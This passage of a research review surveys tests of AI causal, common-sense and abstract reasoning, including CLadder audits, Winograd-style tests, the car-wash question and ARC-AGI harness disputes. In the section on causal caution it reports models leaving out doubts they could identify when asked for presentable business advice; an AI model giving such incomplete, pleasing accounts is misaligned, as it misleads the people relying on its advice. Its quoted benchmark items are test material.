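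The results on collider questions are also hard to explain by shortcuts. In one question, talented students and hard-working students are both more likely to get into elite institutions. Among those admitted, talent and effort have a correlation of −0.66, because a student with less of one usually needed more of the other. The model must say whether talent affects effort. The correct answer is no, as it is for every CLadder question of this type except those worded "does not affect", where it is always yes. This type should be the easiest for a model that had learned how the software writes questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% right and the older GPT-5.2, also with reasoning, got only 59%.

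### Does the audit explain the high scores?

Clarke and colleagues also trained four small open-weight language models on CLadder. Before training, the models scored between 52% and 64%. After 2,000 examples they all scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they all scored above 94%. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. The researchers think larger models would have improved faster than smaller ones if the training had taught them to reason.

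This shows that exposure to CLadder could produce the leading models' scores, but not that it did. Exposure is plausible because copies of the data are all over the internet. Clarke and colleagues also mention another team's report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked. However, GPT-5.5 gained 13 points when it could reason before answering. That gain is hard to explain if the model relied on patterns learned in training, unless reasoning helped it apply them.

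In another experiment, researchers removed information that a causal calculation needs. When they deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. In the clinic example, this would be like deleting the fact that severity affects who gets treated. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance.

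The first result is a serious problem for CLadder, because a test of causal inference should be much harder without the causal structure. The second is less damaging than it looks. A model that cannot calculate the answer to a yes-or-no question has to guess, and general knowledge helps it guess well on questions such as whether smoking causes cancer. Even someone who can do the calculation would have to guess without the numbers. Collider questions can be answered without them, but they make up only about 4% of the set and could add no more than about two points to the score.

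The researchers also removed one token at a time from questions and gave GPT-5.2 each version 100 times. The model always answered one question correctly, but when "hard" was removed from "hard-working", it answered wrong almost every time. It got a nearly identical question right only 8% of the time. These questions asked only for an overall probability. GPT-5.2 answered 75% of questions of that type correctly without reasoning and 99% with it, so the example probably reflects how the model behaves when it has to answer immediately.

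Finally, Clarke and colleagues tested models on 1,200 questions from *CounterBench* (2025), a benchmark of similar yes-or-no questions about counterfactuals. The original study had tested models up to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both with a plain prompt and with CausalCoT. In the audit, every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. If CLadder scores reflected a general ability to reason about counterfactuals, these models should have done much better than chance.

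But the same result does not fit the shortcut explanation well. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% on CounterBench, and the four small models scored 59 to 72% after training on 4,000 CLadder questions. Clarke and colleagues accept that the commercial models therefore do not seem to use the same patterns as the forest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did equally badly, which is suspicious because they differ so much on nearly every other test. The prompt asked for a single word, which might have discouraged some models from working through the problem, though the reasoning models could still have done so before answering. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also score about 50%, so it would help to know how often each model answered yes.

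The audit makes a very strong case that high scores on CLadder don't prove causal reasoning. Its explanation of those scores, that models have learned the software's patterns from exposure to CLadder data, is less certain. The explanation fits the average-effect questions well, but not the collider questions or the failure on CounterBench.

### Replacing words with symbols

Yu and Zhou tested whether models use a different shortcut, their knowledge of familiar causal facts. They replaced the variable names in CLadder's questions with symbols, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, and left the numbers unchanged. On questions about actions, the average accuracy of five small open-weight models fell by 7.6 points, from 61.8% to 54.2%. Nine much larger open-weight models lost 6.7 points. Accuracy fell more on questions about vaccines and smoking than on most others, and replacing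 words that were already nonsense made almost no difference. That is what one would expect if the models had been using what they knew about vaccines and smoking.

Some of the drop may have come from the replacement itself. "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became a question about whether "X₂ coffee" would increase the chance of "ringing X₁". In another printed example, the original question asks about freckles, which the new version calls X₃, but the new question asks about X₂, so its correct answer may differ.

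These models also had to answer without writing any reasoning. When models can work step by step, it seems to matter much less whether the wording is nonsense or ordinary. With CausalCoT, GPT-4 scored 72% on the nonsense questions and 69% on the ordinary ones. In Vamosi's tests, Qwen3 scored 83% and 85%. Yu and Zhou also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which lost only 3.2 points, although they could not extract a usable answer in about a fifth of cases.

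The researchers found larger drops on two tests about everyday situations, in which they replaced every noun. CRASS has 274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE covers ordinary causes and effects. The nine larger models lost about 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE, and even DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 15 on each.

But everyday questions do not come with a causal graph or probabilities, so much of the information needed to answer them is in the nouns. If a man drops a vase on a stone floor, it will probably break, but if an X₁ drops an X₂ on an X₃, we can't tell, because X₂ might be a pillow. People would also be less accurate without the nouns, so the models' drop in accuracy isn't good evidence that they fail to reason about causes. The larger models still got 62% of the altered CRASS questions right, which is more surprising,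 since guessing among four options would give 25%. Some of those questions must be answerable from the verbs and other remaining words.

### Finding causes in a written account

People usually have to find causes in a description of events instead of a list of probabilities. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. In one passage, a patient has a blocked artery that goes untreated for four hours and damages his heart. The questions ask what caused the poor blood supply, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether finding the blockage earlier would have reduced the damage. To limit the use of memorized facts, the researchers kept only pairs of events that three leading models did not label as causally linked when tested without the passage.

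| | Stated cause | Result of an action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |
| People | 96% | 93% | 91% |

The models were nearly as good as people at finding a cause but much worse at counterfactuals. Because all three questions use the same passage, the difference cannot come from some passages being harder to read. The questions about causes mostly test reading comprehension, though, since the passage often states the cause outright. They are not the same as the lowest level of Pearl's ladder, which concerns probabilities.

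The wrong answers help explain the gap. When Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, missed the cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail. On counterfactuals, about half its errors were claims the passage didn't support. In the heart example, one such claim would be that reopening the artery halves the risk of death. A doctor might know such a figure from elsewhere, but the test counts only what follows from the passage. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a failure to stick to the text more than a failure to reason about causes.

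Another possible weakness of the test is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, the wrong options, and the correct answers to the questions about actions and counterfactuals. People then edited and filtered all of them. Worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77%, so unfamiliarity with the format accounts for a small part of the gap.

### When models reason differently from people

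Human causal reasoning has faults of its own, even if a score below the human one suggests that a model reasons worse than people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 American undergraduates on problems in which two independent causes share an effect. For example, either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn. If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely because the sprinkler already accounts for the water, an inference psychologists call explaining away.

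Learning about the other cause lowered the students' estimates by only about 10 percentage points, while most models lowered theirs by much more. People also tend to think that one cause makes the other more likely even when they know nothing about the effect, as though running a sprinkler could bring rain. Most models did not make this mistake.

To describe each reasoner's assumptions, Dettki and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the judgements:

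P(*E*) = 1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*₁)^*C*₁ × (1 − *m*₂)^*C*₂

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if absent, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and *b* is the chance that something else produces the effect. If *b* is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the chance of the effect is 10% with neither cause, 82% with one and 96% with both. The students allowed for unmentioned causes. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strengths were close to 1 and *b* was close to 0, so its answers implied that either stated cause would almost certainly produce the effect and that other causes rarely would.

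Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept nearly the same pattern of judgements when the researchers replaced the variable names with random characters, added irrelevant sentences or asked it to reason step by step. This is good evidence of robustness, because the wording of the problem changed a great deal while its causal structure stayed the same. However, the study covered only one causal structure and gave no exact probabilities, so no single answer was correct. The prompt also did not specify whether other causes were possible.

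Ignoring unmentioned causes is reasonable in a puzzle, but in research it can lead to wrong conclusions. If the records at the factory with the unstudied solvent left out the workers' ages, a model that considered only the listed causes could follow all the rules of causal inference and still wrongly identify the solvent as the cause.

### When models warn that the data are not enough

The right answer to a causal question is often that the data can't settle it. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models point this out. He wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI, each with a correlation that did not establish a cause. In one, report-writing became 40% faster after the company adopted AI, but it had changed its workflow at the same time. He gave each scenario in two forms to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and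 Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one form he asked for an academic analysis "from the perspective of causal relationships", and in the other he asked for advice that managers could present at a meeting.

Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another factor that might explain the result. In the academic form, 92 to 100% of each model's answers were cautious. In the business form, only 7 to 18% were, and nearly all of those came from the one scenario that asked how the company should judge the evidence. The other five scenarios asked for a recommendation or for help explaining a recommendation, and 1 of the 200 answers was cautious. When he asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, between 71% and 100% of the incautious answers became cautious.

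The models evidently could find the problems, since they did so when the prompt mentioned causal relationships. But a model can infer from that phrase what kind of answer to give, so the academic scores are a poor guide to what it would do without a hint. The business prompt also asked for something presentable, so a model may have left out doubts it would have raised in another kind of document. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked only 50 of them himself, all from Opus's business answers, and agreed with 90% of the grades.

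Still, grading errors can't easily explain a drop of more than 80 points. The drop matters for forecasts of AI doing research with little supervision, because a model that notices a missing comparison only when asked about causes would need a person who knows when to ask.

### What a convincing test would need

A test based on the clinic example could distinguish causal reasoning from comparing numbers by giving a model the same records in three versions. In the first, doctors assess severity before choosing a treatment, and nothing else affects both treatment and recovery. In the second, the clinic assigns treatment by tossing a coin and records severity a week later. The third leaves out how the clinic chose the treatment and when it recorded severity. The correct answers, in order, are that treatment helps, that it harms, and that its effect can't be determined from the records.

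Any rule that uses only the numbers gives the same answer to all three. A model that picked randomly among the three answers would get the whole set right about once in 27 attempts. CLadder's yes-or-no format does not allow the third answer, the one most needed for Okumura's business prompts.

The test would also have to guard against learned patterns. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the software and its questions private, or at least training a simple model on the public data and reporting its score alongside the language models' scores. If a random forest could solve the three clinic versions, their wording would probably reveal the answers. People should also check altered questions for mistakes, because one like the freckles mistake can make a correct answer look wrong.

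Passing would show that a model can use a causal structure when someone provides it. Research also requires finding the structure, and none of the tests described here requires a model to choose an experiment. Chinchilla could choose in the earlier experiment, but only among a few features of simple objects. A simulated factory would be a harder test. The software would contain the cause of the workers' illness, but the model would receive only the illness records and a request for advice. It could request other information, such as the workers' ages, or propose a trial in which some workers stop using the solvent. The score would depend on how many workers fell ill after the factory followed the model's advice.

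## Tests of common-sense inference

Most causal tests supply the facts a model needs, but a test of common sense has to leave out the most important one. Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella on the bus and walks home in the rain. Readers infer that she got wet because they know an umbrella is no use to someone who isn't carrying it. A question that stated this rule would test reading comprehension instead. Once someone publishes the question, people state the rule when they discuss the answer online, and the next model can learn the answer as a fact instead of inferring it.

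### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to need common sense and to be hard to pass using statistical tricks. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Its best-known item is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." People take "it" to mean the trophy, but if the last word is "small", they take it to mean the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

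Levesque paired the sentences to defeat shortcuts. The examiner uses only one of each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the nearer noun is right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so it scores 50% on average. The rules also excluded pairs in which a single word gives the answer away. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Pills cannot be pregnant, so the reader can answer without knowing anything else about the situation. Another pair, about a racecar passing a school bus, was excluded because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

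At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than guessing. The first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team had reached 90.1% by November. Both teams started from language models already trained on a great deal of text. The rules excluded sentences that simple word associations could resolve, but such models learn far subtler associations, and nobody could check a sentence against all of them.

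Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped to build the test, concluded that solving these sentences is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. They had expected that a system able to use the knowledge these sentences require would also know much else. That expectation was wrong, and the AGI forecasts rely on the same kind of premise. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011, before any machine had passed the test, that clever engineers would solve this narrow task without solving the problem of understanding. His warning suggests that the test's creators did not simply raise their standard after a machine had met it.

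### WinoGrande, HellaSwag and SimpleBench

To fix this, researchers tried to remove questions that models could answer from statistical patterns. WinoGrande, from 2019, has about 44,000 problems in the same style. Online workers wrote them, and a program then discarded those that a simple classifier could solve. In HellaSwag, from the same year, a model must choose the ending that best continues a short description. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example about a woman outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In a wrong one, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head. A program wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that models often failed to reject.

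The filtering did not solve the problem for long. The model that scored 90.1% on Winograd's sentences had trained on WinoGrande, the harder test. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) criticizes HellaSwag for grammatical errors and nonsensical text, and warns that a test of this kind fails its purpose if a model can choose the answer without reading the description. The ending about the blow-dried dog, for example, is odd enough to reject without the description. Similarly, models could answer some CRASS questions with the nouns removed.

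SimpleBench is a private set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Each question has six options. A question in this style might ask how many snowballs a boy has left if he puts ten in his school bag and gives two to each of three friends the next morning. Subtraction gives four, but the correct answer is zero because the snowballs have melted.

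In 2024 Philip claimed in *Simple Bench* that people could score above 90% on his test, while the best models scored below 50%. The later human baseline was 83.7%. It comes from nine people who answered some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, and in November 2026 SimpleBench listed Claude Fable as the top model, with 81.9%.

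The remaining gap of 1.8 points is about four questions. If the nine people's scores had a standard deviation of ten points, their average would have a standard error of about three, and the baseline would be too imprecise to show that people still do better. The standard prompt's instruction to pick "the most realistic answer" may help models by warning them not to rely on the arithmetic alone.

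### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026 a simpler question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Felix Wunderlich put the question to 53 models, ten times each, for Opper, a company that connects businesses to AI models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*).

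| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The models were right in 106 of 530 attempts, or 20%. Eleven had answered correctly in an earlier single trial, but only five of those were right every time in the repeat. Perplexity's Sonar, one of the other six, had argued in the earlier trial that walking pollutes more because the walker burns food that took energy to produce. In the repeat it made the same argument but recommended walking all ten times.

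Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving. That is far better than the average model but low for a question that supposedly anyone can answer. Some critics call it a trick question, with some justification. Asking whether to walk or drive implies that either would work, so a cooperative listener may look for an interpretation in which that is true, for instance that the car is already there. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) makes the related argument that an earlier comparison of people and models overestimated people and underestimated models, and that both people and weaker models have trouble when a question invites a possibly reasonable inference.

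This defence would be stronger if the models had given that interpretation as their reason, but the wrong answers mostly favoured walking because it saves fuel and is good for the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 even suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. People also ask for advice without listing every requirement, so an assistant that needs them all spelled out would often be useless.

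### What hints and written reasoning change

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each of six prompts. With no extra instructions, the model never answered correctly. Adding details about the user, including where the car was parked, raised its score to 30%. Telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the score to 85%. That instruction doesn't mention where the car is, so the model must have supplied the missing requirement itself.

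However, the same instruction worked far less well inside longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given the instruction alone. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and six of 20 with another.

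Longer reasoning made less difference on a wider set of questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions in 20 categories. Extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3% and GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0%. Tang emphasizes that it also lowered scores in some categories, including a 27-point drop for GPT-5.4 on simple physics. But each category has only five questions, and the percentages fit three answers to each question, so that drop is only four answers out of 15. The models averaged 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese, which suggests that quirks of English wording do not explain most of the errors. Tang did not test people, so the claim that they find all the questions easy is untested.

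A hint can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. A model that always recommended driving would pass the car-wash test, but it would also tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, one version has an unstated requirement, and the other removes it by changing a word or two. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Groups of five people checked every version, and the researchers kept only pairs in which at least four agreed on each answer.

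They measured how much a model's choice depends on the requirement:

*S* = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ

Here *p*ₐ is how often the model picks the option that meets the requirement when it applies, and *p*ᵣ is how often it picks that option when the requirement is gone. A model that always recommends driving has *p*ₐ = *p*ᵣ = 1, so *S* is 0. A perfect model scores 1. The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

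| | Meets the requirement when it applies | Picks the same option when it is gone | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect in the first column but falls behind two other models when the second column is included. The best models score close to people, although the human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the questions. All ten models did better on the first kind of question than on the pairs as a whole, so ordinary tests of hidden requirements overstate their ability.

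Most prompts meant to help did not. Telling four models to think step by step changed *S* by at most 0.013. Li and colleagues also asked them to list the necessary conditions or to break the goal into steps, and only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt gave a reliable gain, of 0.04. A further prompt told models to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing. It cut DeepSeek R1's *S* from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model began applying requirements that did not exist. R1's accuracy on questions with a real requirement barely changed, so a test made up only of those questions would not have revealed the problem.

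### Missing knowledge or a misread question?

Models might make these mistakes because they lack a working knowledge of everyday life, or they might have the knowledge but mistake an odd question for the standard one it resembles, in this case whether a short distance is worth driving. If they lack the knowledge, they should also fail when asked directly for the missing fact, and a general reminder to think about the situation shouldn't help. If they are misreading the question, they should know the fact when asked, recover after a suitable hint and make more mistakes when the resemblance is stronger.

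In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to decide between these explanations using 1,145 requests that common sense rules out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a model to do a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, objected and declined in only 54.8% of cases. The researchers deliberately kept requests that another model failed, so the score doesn't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

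Wu and colleagues then asked four models about the relevant fact without the misleading task. The models gave a sound answer in more than 90% of these cases, and the researchers concluded that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. But they repeated only the cases in which a model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, so it was to be expected that the model knew the fact. DeepSeek R1 did this on 16% of the requests. On another 60%, it carried out the task without raising the problem, and the study doesn't show whether it knew the facts in those cases.

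Wu and colleagues also found that models refused more often when told to check whether a task was possible. But every task was impossible, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. The drop in DeepSeek R1's *S* shows why the test also needed possible tasks.

Changing how strongly the question points to the wrong answer gives better evidence of misreading. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios in three versions each, and average accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading detail became weaker. They also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models, which had to answer immediately, and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B was about 4,400 times as likely to choose walking as driving for the coffee shop, and about 130 times as likely for the car wash. It switched to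 driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and 2 kilometres for the car wash.

So the goal of washing the car did affect the answer, but only as one consideration to weigh against distance. Distance should not matter, because walking leaves the car at home however near the car wash is. This doesn't quite fit either explanation. If the model had mistaken the question for one about coffee, it would have ignored the goal. Instead, it took the goal into account without treating the car's presence as a strict requirement.

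The evidence suggests that, at least in the leading models, errors on written questions come from misreading rather than a general lack of everyday knowledge. These models meet most hidden requirements, and Sonnet 4.5 could work out the one in the car wash question when told to set out the task first. Most of their remaining errors are on questions where an object has to be at the destination, which GPT-5.4 answered correctly only 47% of the time. Stating the requirement helped most in models that often missed it, raising Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points. But a user who already knows which requirement to state doesn't need the model's common sense, and general hints are much less reliable.

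Tests with images and video give more support to the view that models lack something basic. The Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) describes a test by Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian, with 288 images and 234 video clips. The questions include whether a car will fit between two parked ones and who in a room holds unspoken authority. People scored 93.1%, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, and the median of 25 models was 30.9%. The researchers attributed 94% of the errors to vision and 5% to logic, and giving models more room to reason did not help.

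Poor visual perception alone may not explain those errors, because cropping the images to direct the models' attention barely helped either. Recognizing who has authority in a room requires knowing that it matters who looks at whom before speaking. A model without this knowledge may fail to report the glance even if it detects it, and an analyst could then mistake a gap in social knowledge for a failure of vision. A written question avoids this problem because its author has already chosen which details to mention.

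## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Causal and common-sense tests draw on knowledge that people have written down, so a model may do well on them because it has read more than anyone else. The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a test that removed this advantage. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can make a system highly skilled at almost anything by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice.

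François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two complete beginners learn to drive and pass the same test, one after ten lessons and the other after a hundred. They have the same skill, but the first learned more efficiently. To compare AI with people in this way, a test should use tasks nobody could have practised and require only knowledge that everyone already has.

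*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The distinction hardly matters for much ordinary work, since a client whose accounts are correct does not care how many examples the software needed. It matters much more for work that nobody has written a test for, because a system doing that work has to learn from whatever it can observe on the job.

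### Grid puzzles

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A very simple one might look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | Red, red, green, red, red | Green |
| Second example | Blue, yellow, orange | Yellow |
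| Test | Yellow, blue, orange | ? |

The rule is to keep the colour in the middle, so the answer is blue. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes one of the originals, which requires extending a line diagonally from an object to a boundary. People see the grids as pictures, but models usually receive them as numbers, one for each colour. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

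Chollet published 800 of his 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 hidden. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle and solve an average of 64% of the puzzles in one public set. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Language models did poorly on the test until reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules or steps in each puzzle, so people take about 300 seconds on average. The organizers first tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure all were solvable. Again, the organizers published most of the puzzles, about ten for each one they kept private.

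### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go".

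The foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, made 135 games. It published only 25 and split the rest equally between one set for testing commercial models and another for its competition. The private games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the puzzles.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person might well fail several. OpenAI estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

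The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because someone who understands a game should waste few moves. For each level, it is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the median number among people who finished the level. An AI that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15, so an AI that finished the first four levels with twice the human number of actions, and failed the last, would score 0.25 × 10/15, or about 17%. It would have finished 80% of the levels. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus on a level, but no game can count for more than 100%. Only moves count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

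The human standard was originally stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that scores at launch were measured against the second-best of the ten players, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% by that standard. The revised paper gives the model 0.50%.

The table shows how quickly scores have risen on all three versions. The results for November come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

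| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best contest entry | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3, preview version | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
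| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

In November, about eight months after ARC-AGI-3 was released, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% on it, so the test no longer separates the leading models.

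### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out the model's actions and manages its memory.

The dispute began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. It kept the model's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

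According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted settings like these as long as every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for the benchmark. He acknowledged that models from different companies might then run under unequal conditions, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction, it reached 99.9%. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

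The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best score in the Standard harness. It also criticizes the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

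The criticism of that comparison is right, but the headline is overstated. The adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games. Sol had much the same memory settings in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, on the easier public games, so most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the model. A person who forgot everything except their notes after each move would also play worse, but that would not mean ordinary memory was what solved the game.

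Other harnesses give the model much more help. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that makes the model maintain a working model of each game and predict the result of every batch of actions. With it, Sol scored 85.1% on the public games. Anyone can study those games in advance, so such scores may reflect a lot of human problem-solving. In the foundation's tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

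So "Astra solved ARC-AGI-3" is accurate if "Astra" means the model with the memory OpenAI normally gives it. That meaning is reasonable for someone deciding whether to buy Astra, but the Standard score is more useful to a researcher comparing models from several companies.

### The rules that models find

A correct grid does not prove that the solver found the intended rule. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, led by Melanie Mitchell, have studied this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside". In 2023 GPT-4 did much worse than people on these puzzles. By 2025 o3 had caught up, so *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked models to state their rules as well as their answers.

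Claude Sonnet 4 produced the right answer to one of the puzzles with the middle-colour rule, but it gave a different rule. Its rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In the small puzzle above, the usual codes are 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow and 7 for orange. Claude's rule fits both examples, because green is the only colour that appears once in the first and 4 is the second smallest number in the second. But in the test it gives yellow instead of blue, because it depends on the size of numbers that the designers assigned to the colours arbitrarily.

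With Python tools available, o3 answered 76% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 73% for people. It gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct answers, while people did so for about 7% of theirs. The researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules, so the 7% figure is uncertain. People also saw the puzzles as pictures while the models saw them as numbers, and a person given only numbers might look for numerical patterns too.

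By contrast, accuracy alone understated the models' ability when they received pictures. o3 produced the right grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%, so it sometimes understood a puzzle but failed to draw the answer.

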